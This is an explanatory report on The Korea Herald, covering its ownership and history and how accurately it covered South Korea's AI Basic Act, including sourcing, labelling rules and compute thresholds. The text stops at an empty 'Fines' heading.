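# The Korea Herald and its reporting on AI and technology policy

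## What is The Korea Herald, and who owns it?

The Korea Herald is an English-language daily newspaper in Seoul. It first appeared in August 1953, less than three weeks after the Korean War armistice. Its publisher, Herald Corporation, also produces the Herald Business, a Korean-language business daily. Jungheung Group, a construction company, has controlled both papers since 2019. On its website, Herald Corporation calls The Korea Herald "the nation's No. 1 English newspaper" and claims to distribute its content to some 80 countries. The paper is one of only a handful of regular sources on South Korean technology for people who don't read Korean. Its coverage includes the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on AI, which took effect on 22 January 2026.

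### Origins as a government newspaper

The Korea Herald began as The Korean Republic, a four-page tabloid. The paper's own front-page archive dates the first issue to 15 August 1953, the anniversary of Korea's liberation from Japan. According to Herald Corp.'s timeline, the publisher was the Korea Information Service, a company that started the same month. Catalogue entries in the Online Archive of California also list the Service as publisher for issues from 1953 to 1963.

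South Korea already had an English daily, The Korea Times, which had started in November 1950 with help from the state, which wanted American and other UN troops to hear the Korean side of the war. President Syngman Rhee later declared martial law and pushed for a constitutional change to direct presidential elections because he doubted that an assembly with a strong opposition would re-elect him. The Korea Times criticised him for it. 이 (2011), in *영어신문의 외교사적 역할*, a Korean-language study of The Korean Republic's first year, explains that Rhee's government then decided to start another English newspaper to take over the work of presenting Korea to foreigners.

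Rhee controlled the paper closely. From the first issue, foreign editorial writers discussed the content and tone of the editorials with him, and editorials by Koreans appeared only after February 1961. The study bases this on material from the Herald's own company-history committee. The paper ran 301 editorials in its first year, about 60 percent of them on foreign affairs. They called for unification by a march north, as much American military and economic aid as Korea could get, and resistance to Japanese rearmament. After The New York Times reported on a plan for a neutral, unified Korea, the paper replied that "Korea is not neutral" and never would be. The paper also criticized its American patrons. A March 1954 editorial said that four US presidents, from Theodore Roosevelt to Truman, had each let Korea down.

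Karl Hongkee, a director of the paper, wrote to an American general, Taylor, to ask for help distributing it among US personnel. He described it as a reflection of official government policy and a medium for government announcements, according to an archive summary at the University of Maryland.

In June 1962 the Korea Information Service also took on the government's official gazette. The Korean Republic was renamed The Korea Herald in August 1965, but the Service did not disband until September 1975. By then the company had a second newspaper, the Naeway Business Journal, a forerunner of today's Herald Business. It is hard to say exactly when the government's hold on the Herald ended. The present owners are a better guide to the newsroom in 2026 than editorials from the 1950s.

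### From Hong Jung-wook to a builder

Hong Jung-wook became chief executive in December 2002 and led the group for more than sixteen years. In 2003 he relaunched the Korean-language daily as The Herald Business. In 2012 the company took the name Herald Corporation and the motto "Re-imagine! Life beyond Media". By the middle of the decade it also had English-immersion villages, an art business, a philharmonic orchestra and a maker of cleansing juices.

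Hong sold control to Jungheung in 2019. *Builder takes over the Korea Herald*, a report in the rival Korea Times, described Jungheung as a builder based in Gwangju, in the south-west, with assets of 9.5 trillion won (about $8 billion) and a well-known apartment brand, Jungheung S-Class. The company signed contracts for 47.8 percent of the group, short of a majority but enough to take control. Hong told staff that the Herald needed bold investment in content and mobile services, and that he had chosen Jungheung after a search. The purchase went through in June, and a month later Jungheung's chairman, Jung Chang-sun, also became chairman of Herald Corporation.

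Hur (2026), in *Why a Mid-Sized Construction Firm Is Being Mentioned as a Candidate*, wrote that Korean construction firms have long sought to buy newspapers and broadcasters to improve their brands. Hur was writing about the financial trouble of another publisher, the JoongAng Ilbo, whose rumoured bidders included two more builders, Booyoung and Hoban.

Jungheung promised very little about editorial independence that an outsider could hold it to. Hong told staff that Jungheung had shown its willingness to ensure the papers' independence, but he was the seller describing the buyer's attitude to employees who had reason to be nervous. Jung's report mentions no charter, no vote for journalists on their editor and no outside monitor. Whether Jungheung has kept its word since then is an open question, and a hard one to answer from outside, because an owner's influence shows mostly in the stories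 that a paper doesn't run. A builder's obvious interests are in land and housing policy, which are some way from AI rules, although it could also gain from the construction of data centres.

The Herald's two main English-language rivals are The Korea Times and Korea JoongAng Daily. The Korea Times is almost three years older than the Herald and, in *Korea Times History* (2017), claims to be the longest-running independent daily. Korea JoongAng Daily is the English edition of the JoongAng Ilbo, which entered a creditor-led workout in July 2026, according to Financial News' *"More than 75% of creditors agreed" JoongAng Ilbo enters workout* (2026). By September the JoongAng Ilbo was looking for an investor, according to Money Today's *'Corporate Workout' JoongAng Ilbo Pursues New Share Acquisition M&A Through Public Tender* (2026).

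### Who runs it and who edits it

On 10 June 2026, Herald Corporation put one executive, Kim Hyung-gon, in charge of both The Korea Herald and the company's marketing division. According to Shin (2026), in *Herald appoints Kim Hyung-gon as Korea Herald chief, marketing head*, Kim joined the Korean-language business daily as a reporter in 1995, ran desks including politics, industry and financial investment, and became its editor-in-chief in 2019. In 2021 he moved to the commercial side as head of marketing, responsible for advertising sales, external affairs and content business.

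As head of the newspaper, Kim knows how a newsroom works, and he is also responsible for the company's advertising income. Many newspapers try to keep the person who sells the advertising separate from the person who runs the paper, but Kim does both. This matters for AI coverage because the companies with large AI plans are often potential advertisers. Many belong to a chaebol, a large and usually family-controlled Korean business group such as Samsung, SK, LG or Hyundai. Kim's double role is not evidence that anyone has softened a story.

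Lee Joo-hee, the managing editor, oversees the editing. She still held that post in November 2026, when an association of Korea University alumni in journalism gave her one of its annual awards. She joined the paper in 2000 and has headed both its business desk and its politics and social affairs desk, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea Herald managing editor wins Korea University journalism award* (2026). An AI law that is also an industrial policy is a subject for both desks.

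The company reshuffled the desks below her that month. 박 (2026), in *[인사] ㈜헤럴드*, a Korean-language staff notice of 23 November, named Park Han-na as head of the industry desk and Lee Ji-yoon as head of politics and society. It assigned seven other journalists to the industry desk, including Ahn Sung-mi, Jie Ye-eun and Moon Joon-hyun. Less than two weeks later, according to *[인사] 헤럴드* (신, 2026), Ahn became a team leader on the industry desk and Song Seung-hyun became the team leader for social affairs.

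### The Investor

Four of these names, Lee Ji-yoon, Park Han-na, Ahn Sung-mi and Song Seung-hyun, also appear on the staff page of The Investor, a smaller English-language business news site that began in June 2016 as an in-house startup of the Herald. According to its *About Us* page, the site was launched because of a "dire need" for a business news service with "professional and original content". Lee was its senior editor and technology specialist. Ahn covered cars and multinational firms, Park covered biotechnology and pharmaceuticals, and Song, the youngest, covered consumer goods and the chaebol. The site also offered English versions of Korean corporate disclosures, which it claimed no other site in the country offered, and listed the Electronic Times, a Korean technology newspaper, as a content partner.

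The Investor was still online in September 2026, and the Herald Business still links to it as a member of the media group. It is unclear whether it still publishes its own reporting. Its staff page describes Song as the newest and youngest member of the team, which suggests that nobody has updated the page for years. Half of the eight journalists listed there share their names with people who now hold desk posts at the Herald. Most likely, the parent paper absorbed the team. If so, The Investor's main legacy for AI coverage is a group of business reporters who now run Herald desks, including a technology specialist in charge of politics and society.

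### How AI stories reach readers

The Herald's website has no section for AI. Its business menu lists Industry, Technology, Mobility, Consumer, Economy and Market, and there are separate menus for national news, world news and opinion. A reader who follows only the Technology page will miss a good deal. *LG Group retains CEOs, elevates R&D talent in 2027 reshuffle* (Jie, 2026), about LG Group's executive appointments, ran under Industry. *SK reshuffles energy chiefs, names SK hynix development head* (Moon, 2026), a similar story about the chipmaker SK hynix sending its development chief to a new organisation in the United States, ran under Companies. Jie and Moon both work on the industry desk, which produces much of the corporate coverage of AI.

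The main government body to know is the Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry), which drafted the detailed rules under the AI Basic Act and enforces the law. It also writes the guidance companies work from, such as the standards for labelling AI-generated content described in The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* The Herald may cover a ministry announcement as technology news, as politics or in an editorial.

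The site also has a page for PR Newswire, which distributes press releases. The material there comes from companies, so readers may want to check which page a corporate AI announcement is on before treating it as the Herald's reporting.

Many foreign readers see the Herald's articles without visiting its site. The paper belongs to the Asia News Network, an alliance of Asian newspapers that republishes members' articles abroad. Its articles can therefore reach readers in other Asian countries who have never heard of the Herald and may have no second Korean source to compare them with. If the original gets a detail of the law wrong, the reprint will usually repeat the mistake.

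### The company's own use of AI

Herald Corporation published its first machine-written articles in English in September 2016, according to its timeline, which describes them as the first in Korea. The Herald Business followed with machine-written articles in Korean in January 2017. This was about six years before ChatGPT made machine-written text common, and long before Korea had any law on labelling it.

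Ten years later, the more visible use is translation. The Herald Business attaches English versions to articles its reporters wrote in Korean. Shin's notice about Kim Hyung-gon is one of these English versions. It links to the Korean original, and a line at the foot discloses "the assistance of AI translation services". The Korean staff notices of November and December also link to English versions.

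As a result, one company now publishes two streams of English news under the Herald name. Reporters at The Korea Herald write for foreign readers, and their editors can explain Korean terms and institutions. The translated Herald Business articles were written for Koreans, who need no such explanation, and software then put them into English. This hardly matters for a staff notice, but it might for a story about a statute, because a Korean legal term can have several plausible English translations and the choice can change what a company thinks it must do. Readers can learn from the footer that software helped with the translation, but not whether an editor checked it.

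Herald Corporation labels these translations, but it is harder to find a general public policy covering what its journalists may use AI for, who checks the output and when readers will be told. Competitors have disclosed more. The Hankook Ilbo, sister paper of The Korea Times, has guidelines on the use of AI, and in April 2024 it gave its newsroom an in-house assistant it had built on OpenAI's technology, The AsiaN reported. Korea JoongAng Daily publishes general editorial guidelines that may form part of a journalist's employment contract.

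The Herald's editor, Lee Joo-hee, is familiar with the subject. *Of bytes and bridges* (Tam, 2026), an April 2026 report for the Asia News Network, covers a conference in Seoul of 41 journalists from 30 countries. Lee moderated the opening panel, and a Yonhap News Agency reporter moderated the one on AI in the newsroom. Pavel Kasík, a Czech science journalist, polled more than a dozen participants on how they work with AI. One question that came out of the poll was where to draw the line when AI writes part of an article.

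## How did it report the AI Basic Act, and whom did it quote?

The Herald articles on the AI Basic Act that are easiest to find abroad date from January 2026, the month the law took effect. Two are news reports by Jie Ye-eun of the industry desk, and the third is an unsigned opinion piece. Most of the views in them come from officials and people in the technology industry. Three sentences cover civic groups, whose main complaint is that the law is too weak.

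### From passage to enforcement

The National Assembly merged 19 bills into one law and passed it on 26 December 2024, according to OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The science ministry presented a draft of the enforcement decree, the regulation that fills in the law's thresholds and definitions, on 8 September 2025. Public notice of the decree ran from 12 November to 22 December, and both law and decree took effect on 22 January 2026. By then the Assembly had amended the law once, on 30 December 2025. The last parts of that amendment took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), and the ministry spent the autumn preparing another amendment.

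The earliest Herald article on the law that is easy to find dates from 12 January 2026. Herald reports on the bill's passage, the September draft, the public notice and the first amendment are harder to find. The bill passed by 260 votes to 1, as 이 (2026) noted in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*, and the Herald, as a Seoul daily, almost certainly reported the vote. Still, anyone following the law's first year from abroad would need other outlets.

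Some events that year matter for judging the later coverage. The ministry missed its own June deadline for the draft decree, according to Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a paper for the Stimson Center, an American think tank. Two days after the comment period closed, the ministry named the five issues that had drawn the most objections. They included who counts as an AI business and how a company finds out whether its product is high-impact AI, the category for AI in sensitive fields. The ministry still planned only minor changes, according to MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025). The December amendment mostly promoted the industry. It told public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, and it exempted institutions from liability for damage those products cause, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes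 National Assembly*.

### 12 January: why be first?

Ten days before the AI Basic Act took effect, *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI* (Jie, 2026) explained why the government was in a hurry. The EU had legislated earlier but was applying its rules slowly, and Washington was deadlocked, so a country that acted now might shape the rules that others adopt. According to Jie, the hurry burdened companies that didn't know what the law required of them.

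Jie quoted five people and named two. Lim Mun-yeong, standing vice chairman of the presidential council on AI strategy, said, "We can't delay indefinitely." Choi Kyung-jin, president of the Korea Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law, called the law's start "only the beginning". The unnamed three were a professor of international law at a university in Seoul, an industry source, and a project lead at a mid-sized AI firm. The professor was the harshest critic, saying the law felt like "a policy race for headlines". The industry source complained that there was no way to know whether a product counted as high-impact AI and that the ministry had given only vague answers, and Jie included no reply from the ministry to this complaint.

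The article gives about equal space to the government's reasons and the companies' complaints, roughly seven of its 26 paragraphs each. Three more cover legal scholars and unspecified critics, and eight explain the law. Civic groups get one 34-word paragraph near the end. It reports their view that the law could end up merely symbolic without independent oversight and meaningful penalties, and mentions algorithmic bias and biometric surveillance. Jie did not name any of the groups or quote anyone from them.

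She frames the law as Korea's entry in a race, writing that "Seoul smells opportunity." With that framing, the obvious questions are whether Korea will win and what the law will cost its companies. The article lists hiring algorithms among the sensitive uses but doesn't discuss the job applicants they turn down. This is a reasonable choice for a business reporter shortly before a compliance deadline, but a foreign reader could easily conclude that the main doubt about the law in Korea was whether companies could comply with it.

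### 22 January: the ministry's briefing

The second article, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), came from a study session that the science ministry held for reporters two days before the law took effect. It quotes one person, Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister in charge of AI policy. Kim speaks in four of the 14 paragraphs, and five more cite the ministry, the government or unnamed officials. The remaining five explain the law without a source. The article includes no comment from companies, scholars or civic groups. Only Kim mentions startups' worries: "We know smaller companies and ventures have their own worries."

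Jie had good reason to base her explainer on an official briefing, since the ministry knows best how it means to enforce the law, but the article is weaker for passing on the ministry's assessment of the law as well. She called enforcement "intentionally light". She also reported two government statements: that no service in Korea yet counted as high-impact AI, and that no AI model anywhere met the criteria for the law's safety duties. In the article these read as reassurance for companies. A critic who thought the law too weak would have pointed out that they mean its heaviest duties applied to nobody on its first day, but Jie quoted no such critic. She also didn't go back to the industry source who, ten days earlier, couldn't find out whether a product was covered, to ask whether the ministry's answer had settled the matter.

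The headline of the Asia News Network's version ends with "first in world", and Jie's opening sentence makes a similar claim. The first quotation from Kim is "This is not about boasting that we are the first in the world".

Jie's beat probably explains much of this. Her profile, published with *Korea's AI chief puts execution at heart of national AI push* (Jie, 2026), lists Samsung, SK, LG, Apple, Google and OpenAI among the companies she covers, and also lists the science ministry and the fair trade commission. She therefore covers both the regulator and the companies it regulates, and presumably talks to both often. Advocacy groups aren't on the list. That seems a more likely explanation for the thin paragraph on civic groups than pressure from advertisers or the owner, for which there is no evidence here.

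### The 98 percent

Jie's most striking evidence in the first article was a survey by Startup Alliance, which represents Korean startups. She wrote that 98 percent of the country's AI startups hadn't formally begun to comply, "citing unclear guidance", but didn't give the sample size.

The Korea Times (2025) reported that Startup Alliance surveyed 101 AI startups and that 98 percent said they had no response system for complying with the law. Of the startups surveyed, 48.5 percent didn't know the law and were unprepared, and another 48.5 percent knew about it but were ill-prepared. Each of those groups is 49 companies, and the 2 percent who were ready are two companies. That leaves one startup, which presumably gave some other answer that the newspaper left out.

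None of the news reports give the exact survey question. An editorial in the business daily Financial News, *World's First Implementation of AI Law* (2025), ran beside a Startup Alliance graphic on "awareness and preparedness", so respondents probably chose between statements that combined the two. The reports also don't explain how Startup Alliance picked the 101 companies, which matters because it wasn't neutral. Earlier in 2025 it had published a report asking the government to design the decree around industry's views, according to Asia Business Daily's *Startup Alliance Publishes Report on Key Issues of AI Basic Act*.

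Jie's phrase "citing unclear guidance" is doubtful, because nearly half of the startups weren't familiar with the law at all, and unclear guidance is an odd explanation for that. The questionnaire may have asked for reasons, but the other accounts mention none. The timing also makes the figure less alarming. Newspapers reported it in mid-December, when the comment period was still open and the decree wasn't final. A small company that sensibly waited for the final rules before spending money on compliance would have counted as unprepared. The survey is decent evidence that few startups were ready at that point, but it does little to show that the law was unworkable.

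On 27 January the Malaysian daily The Star reprinted an unsigned Herald opinion piece as *AI law* (2026). The piece restated the figure as the share of AI startups that said they were prepared, "only 2%", and didn't give the sample size either.

### Other papers' sources

The Herald's sourcing looks better beside that of its competitors. The Korea Times report of 14 December 2025 attributes nearly everything to unnamed people in the industry. *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026), which the Israeli outlet Ynetnews published on the day the law took effect, cites better-known people but also cites no civic group.

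| Report | Named people quoted | Unnamed people quoted | Civic groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jie, 12 January | An official of the presidential AI council; the head of an AI law association | A law professor, an industry source, a project lead | One paragraph, no group named |
| Jie, 22 January | A deputy science minister | None | None |
| The Korea Times, 14 December | None | An official of an internet industry association, another industry official, an official at an AI content company | None |
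| Ynetnews, 22 January | The co-head of Startup Alliance; President Lee Jae Myung | A ministry spokesperson | None |

The Herald's article of 12 January has the widest range of the four. Its weak point is that it relies on an anonymous industry source, whom readers can't assess. Jie used a Startup Alliance survey but quoted nobody from the organisation, although its co-head, Lim Jung-wook, was willing to complain under his own name. Ynetnews quoted him on the "bit of resentment" among founders that Korea had to go first.

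The two reports of 22 January also describe the same penalty, a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000), in opposite ways. Ynetnews introduced it by saying that penalties "can be hefty", although it added that European fines are much higher. Jie presented it as part of a light regime, which was also how the ministry saw it.

### Too vague or too weak?

Koreans were arguing about the law well before January. When the ministry published the draft decree in November 2025, the business daily Hankyung gave both positions in its headline, "Effectively unregulated" and "Detrimental to competitiveness". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists that article as Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*.

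Industry objects that the law is vague and therefore expensive. Lee's Stimson paper explains that companies can't tell what high-impact AI covers, and that a five-person startup faces the same duties as a large firm with a legal department. At least one lawmaker proposed delaying the law until January 2029. A Financial News editorial argued that the content industry could shrink rapidly if every work made with some help from AI has to be labeled as AI-generated.

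Civil society objects that the law does too little for the people AI affects. Human rights lawyers point out that it doesn't protect individuals against impersonation or fraud. Lee gives the example of Grok, the xAI model that in January 2026 could turn ordinary photos into sexually explicit ones. Under the AI Basic Act, xAI would only have to label such an image, or pay a fine of up to 30 million won if it didn't, and the person in the photo would get nothing. Korea's human rights commission also criticised the decree's unclear wording, which it expected to create loopholes. Companies were complaining about the same vagueness. Depending on how cautious it is, a company that can't tell whether the law covers it may spend money unnecessarily or decide that it isn't covered.

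The Herald covered industry's side in some detail, including the unclear definition, the technical trouble with watermarks and the delayed product launches. The opinion piece went further, arguing that a startup under suspicion could lose its investors long before any fine arrived, and that foreign platforms would face looser enforcement than Korean firms. It accepted, however, that having no law "would be worse" and asked for clearer thresholds and compliance models for startups. Civil society's side got only 34 words, in Jie's first article. None of the three January pieces mentions the human rights commission or the lack of any remedy for victims.

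The Korea Herald gave rights more space in December 2026, in an article on its diplomatic page in which diplomats and officials made the case for them. *EU, Korea call for stronger human rights safeguards in AI era* (Kumar, 2026) reports that Shin Hee-sun, a South Korean foreign ministry official, warned a conference in Seoul about AI surveillance and automated hiring. She added that more autonomous machines would make it harder to establish who is responsible for harm. The first law the article discusses is the EU's, which the EU ambassador summed up as "The bigger the risks, the stricter the rules".

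### Did the Herald follow the amendments?

The argument over scope was still going on in November 2026. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), a report for the technology news site ZDNet Korea, covered a seminar where a lawyer, Kang Ji-won, described one gap in the law. A bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications could argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI, and so isn't an AI business under the law. It might then not have to tell applicants that software had assessed them, and they can hardly challenge the result if they don't know that. Kang didn't claim that this reading was correct, but she said the law should rule it out. She also complained that the limits of high-impact AI were unclear, for example whether it includes setting insurance premiums. The ministry had listed both problems among its five disputed issues eleven months earlier.

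The ministry had been working on a reform since March, when it set up a study group of about 50 people with separate panels for academics, industry and civil society. A smaller team began drafting legal text from the group's ideas in September, and the ministry aimed to pursue the changes in the last quarter of the year, according to 이. The agency running the work was considering alternative versions of the same article on the most divisive points.

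*고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) lists nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act that members of the National Assembly filed between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage AI models that endanger national security, and another would add AI that assigns work or manages staff to the high-impact category. A third, by contrast, would relax the labelling rule for simple edits such as colour correction. *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의…공공서비스·국민 권리 강화* (김, 2026) reports that 12 lawmakers proposed a separate law in September that would let citizens demand an explanation or a review of an AI decision.

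Herald articles about the study group, the drafting team or these bills are hard to find. At the end of August Jie covered the first press briefing by Ha Jung-woo, the new standing vice chair of the presidential AI council, whose three stated priorities did not include revising the law. ZDNet Korea ran at least four stories with the law's name in the headline between 20 October and 16 November. A general newspaper can't match a technology site's coverage of a technology law, but English-speaking companies with customers in Korea have few other sources, and the rules they had just learned were about to change.

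The Herald does have a regular feature on legislation, Bills in Focus, a digest of new and pending bills. Its journalists don't select the bills. A Seoul law firm, D&A, writes the digest and the paper republishes it. Six issues from autumn 2026 contain 28 items, and none of them concerns the AI Basic Act. Their titles give a fair idea of D&A's interests:

- September: *Stress testing mandate for high-risk ETFs, domestic production tax credit eligibility expansion* (Lee, 2026)
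- October: *Penalties for obstructing personal data breach probes, stronger sanctions for collusion* (2026), *Investment for SMEs in security strategic sectors* (2026) and *Inheritance tax rate cut, tougher penalties for financial data breaches* (2026)
- November: *Expansion of national strategic tech sectors* (2026) and *Korea eyes tougher telecom fines, reforms IPO rules* (2026)

The digest has only four or five items an issue, so it leaves out most of what the Assembly does, and D&A leans towards tax, finance and competition law. The nine amendment bills date from the summer, so an earlier issue may have included one. The headlines of several earlier issues mention a tax credit for AI data centres and easier use of data for training robots, but not the AI Basic Act.

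## How accurate was its account of what the law requires?

The Herald's two news reports of January 2026 described the outline of the AI Basic Act correctly but got several of its rules wrong. On 12 January Jie made the law look stricter than it is, especially on labelling. On 22 January she corrected the labelling rule, but most of her new mistakes made the law look more lenient than it is. This may be because she relied partly on industry sources for the first article and on the ministry for the second.

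The National Assembly passed the Act, the government issued the final enforcement decree on 21 January, and the science ministry began publishing guidelines the next day. Companies must obey the Act and the decree. Eichen points out in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the guidelines only interpret them and aren't legally binding. Jie wrote her first article before the final decree was issued, but a draft had been public since September.

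| Claim | Date | Whose statement | Provision | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI-generated images, video and audio need a visible label and a hidden watermark | 12 Jan | Herald | Act, Art. 31; decree, Art. 23 | Wrong |
| Only content that could pass for real needs clear disclosure; metadata will do for the rest | 22 Jan | Herald | Same | Right, but leaves out a required notice |
| The law excludes personal or noncommercial use | 22 Jan | Herald | Act, Art. 2 | Wrong test |
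| Companies need no prior approval | 12 Jan | Herald | Act, Art. 33 | Right |
| High-impact AI includes medical devices, energy, hiring and nuclear facilities | 12 Jan | Herald | Act, Art. 2 | Right |
| Firms with high-impact AI must report safety protocols to the government | 12 Jan | Herald | Act, Art. 34 | Wrong |
| High-impact AI means fully automated systems | 22 Jan | Herald | Act, Art. 2 | Not in the Act |
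| No Korean service is high-impact yet | 22 Jan | Officials | Ministry guidelines | Depends on the ministry's narrow reading |
| Korea sets technical thresholds where the EU looks at uses | 22 Jan | Herald | Act, Arts. 2 and 32 | Wrong |
| No existing model meets the high-performance criteria | 22 Jan | Officials | Decree, Art. 24 | Doubtful |
| Fines follow only if a company ignores an order | 22 Jan | Herald | Act, Art. 43 | Wrong in two cases |
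| No criminal penalties | 22 Jan | Herald | Act, Arts. 42 and 43 | Right for AI companies' duties |
| No investigations or sanctions in the grace period | 22 Jan | Officials | Ministry policy | Leaves out exceptions |
| "World's first comprehensive" AI law | 12 Jan | Herald | None | Wrong without qualification |
| First country with safety rules for frontier AI | 22 Jan | Herald and officials | Act, Art. 32 | Literally defensible, but misleading |

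### Labelling

Article 31 of the Act imposes three duties. A company that offers a product using generative or high-impact AI must tell users so in advance. A company that offers generative AI must also mark the output as AI-generated. If sounds, images or video are hard to tell from real ones, users must be able to recognise clearly that AI made them. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), a law review article by a Seoul National University professor, attributes the overlap between the second and third duties to a drafting error.

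The decree resolves most of the overlap. A company can mark ordinary output with either a label that people can see or hear or one that only a machine can read, such as metadata, but deepfakes need one that people can see or hear. Jie's first article was therefore wrong to say that everything needs both a visible label and an invisible watermark. It was already wrong when it appeared, because the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release of 12 November, allowed machine-readable marks as an alternative.

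Jie's second article draws the right distinction but leaves out a condition. A company that relies on a hidden mark must also tell the user at least once, in text or by voice, that AI made the output. A developer who followed the article and only embedded the metadata would break the rule.

The kind of label required also depends on where the user sees the content, according to Shin & Kim, a Seoul law firm. Inside a chatbot or a game, a notice or logo on the screen is enough. Once the user can download or share the content, the file itself needs the mark. That includes text files, which Jie's first list of images, video and audio leaves out. A deepfake video normally needs a visible sign for its whole length, though the rule is looser for artistic works.

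The second article wrongly bases the law's exclusion on "personal or noncommercial use." The law applies to businesses that provide AI or AI-based services, not to people who only use them, whether or not they make money. Shin & Kim give the example of a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora, who counts as a user and has no duty to label them. A film studio that puts AI-generated effects into a commercial release has no labelling duty either. This leaves a large gap in a rule that, as Jie wrote in her first article, was meant to stop deepfakes slipping through. Park argues that the end users outside the law are responsible for most deepfakes.

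### High-impact AI

The statute's definition has two parts. The system must be able to significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights, and someone must use it in a listed field. In CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, the list has ten named fields:

- energy supply
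- drinking water
- health care systems
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations
- judgments with a significant effect on someone's rights, such as hiring and loan decisions
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public
- student assessment in schools

An eleventh entry lets the government add others by decree.

That definition does not require full automation. Under Article 34 of the Act, companies must put people in charge of managing and supervising high-impact AI. That duty would be odd if having a human reviewer took a system out of the category.

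The narrower wording comes from the ministry. After companies and other agencies complained that the law would duplicate existing rules, the ministry narrowed the definition in a guideline rather than asking the Assembly to change it. According to Park, the guideline covers "fully automated hiring" and fully automated electricity or water supply, and largely leaves out systems where a person makes the final decision. Jie almost certainly got the phrase "fully automated systems" from the ministry's briefing two days before the guideline came out, and she presented it as the legal definition.

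Even as a summary of the guideline, it is overstated. The guideline also includes some loan reviews that AI significantly affects, some police uses of biometric data, and school exams and student records, without requiring full automation. Jie gave finance as an example of a fully automated field. A lender who relied on her statement could wrongly conclude that a loan officer's signature is enough to exclude a loan review.

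The officials' statement that no Korean service was yet high-impact depends on this narrow reading. Kim (2026) gave a slightly different account in *South Korea enforces world's first comprehensive AI law*, an Aju Press report from the same day, saying that self-driving vehicles at Level 4 or above already met the threshold. Both accounts could be true if such vehicles belong to the category but the ministry didn't think anyone was offering a qualifying service yet. The category may have little effect on those vehicles anyway, because the decree excuses self-driving cars from some or all of the high-impact duties if they comply with the laws of their own sector.

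A court could read the Act more broadly than the ministry does. Park expects trouble over the related question of who must protect whom. Suppose a developer builds a hiring system, a startup resells it, and a company uses it to reject a job applicant. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer and the hiring company both have duties to protect the applicant. Under the Korean guidelines, the developer and the startup have duties to protect the hiring company, which counts as the "user". Park helped draft proposals to amend the law and sits on a division of the presidential AI council, so this is a critic's account, but it follows the guidelines' definitions closely.

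That makes Jie's phrase "firms operating such systems" misleading. A bank or hospital that buys high-impact AI operates it in the ordinary sense, yet the ministry puts no duties on it. Her list of duties is also misleading. Companies with high-impact AI must make a risk management plan, post its key points on their premises or website and keep records for five years, but Article 34 doesn't require them to report their safety protocols to the government. That duty applies to high-performance AI. She also described high-impact AI as any system whose "failure" could harm life, property or basic rights. The definition doesn't include property, and a system can qualify even when it works as intended.

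Jie was right that companies can launch AI without approval. An earlier version of the bill went further, declaring a principle of allowing first and regulating later. Civic groups objected, Korea's human rights commission recommended deleting the principle in 2023, and the Assembly later removed it. A company that is unsure about its status can ask the ministry for a formal answer under Article 33. The November draft gave the ministry 30 days to reply and let it extend that once by another 30. Jie reported an industry source's complaint about vague answers but didn't mention that this procedure would become available ten days later.

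### High-performance AI

Article 32 puts safety duties on companies whose AI systems took a very large amount of computation to train. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the ministry. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. Under the decree, the duties apply only if the system also uses state-of-the-art technology and its risks could have a broad and significant impact on life, safety or fundamental rights.

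A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the model. For a model with 10^12 active parameters (those it actually uses for each token), the sum is:

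10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

The model reaches the Korean threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. The threshold applies to total computation, however long the training takes. Jie correctly described it as "cumulative training computation", although she didn't give the number. Lee's Stimson Center paper describes the threshold as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed.

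Jie's contrast with Europe is wrong about both Korea and the EU. She wrote that the EU targets AI by its use, in areas such as health care and recruitment, while Korea "instead applies technical thresholds". Korea's high-impact category also targets AI by its use, often in the same areas. The EU's AI Act also has a technical threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Korean figure. The model in the example would exceed the EU threshold at about 1.7 trillion tokens. At 15 trillion, it would be at nine times the EU threshold but still just under the Korean one.

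She could have cited real differences between the two laws. Unlike the EU, Korea bans no uses of AI, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* notes. Korea's computation test also covers AI systems in general, while the EU's applies only to general-purpose models.

Officials told Jie that no model in the world met the high-performance criteria. In September 2025 the ministry had said that no model met the computation criterion, though it expected some eventually would, according to The Asia Business Daily. That was probably wrong at the time. Park cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, both released before September 2025. Park calls such figures speculative, since the companies don't publish their own. But for both models to fall below the threshold of 10^26, Epoch's estimates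 would have to be too high by a factor of five for Grok 4 and nearly four for GPT-4.5.

The ministry could still defend its January statement using the decree's other two conditions. It would be hard to dispute that Grok 4 was state of the art in 2025, so the defence depends on whether its risks were broad and significant enough. By December 2026, after another year of larger training runs, the statement is very hard to defend on computation, and outsiders can't check how the ministry judges the risk. Park also questions the threshold itself, because it doesn't count the computation models do while answering, which Park says now gives them much of their ability.

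### Fines

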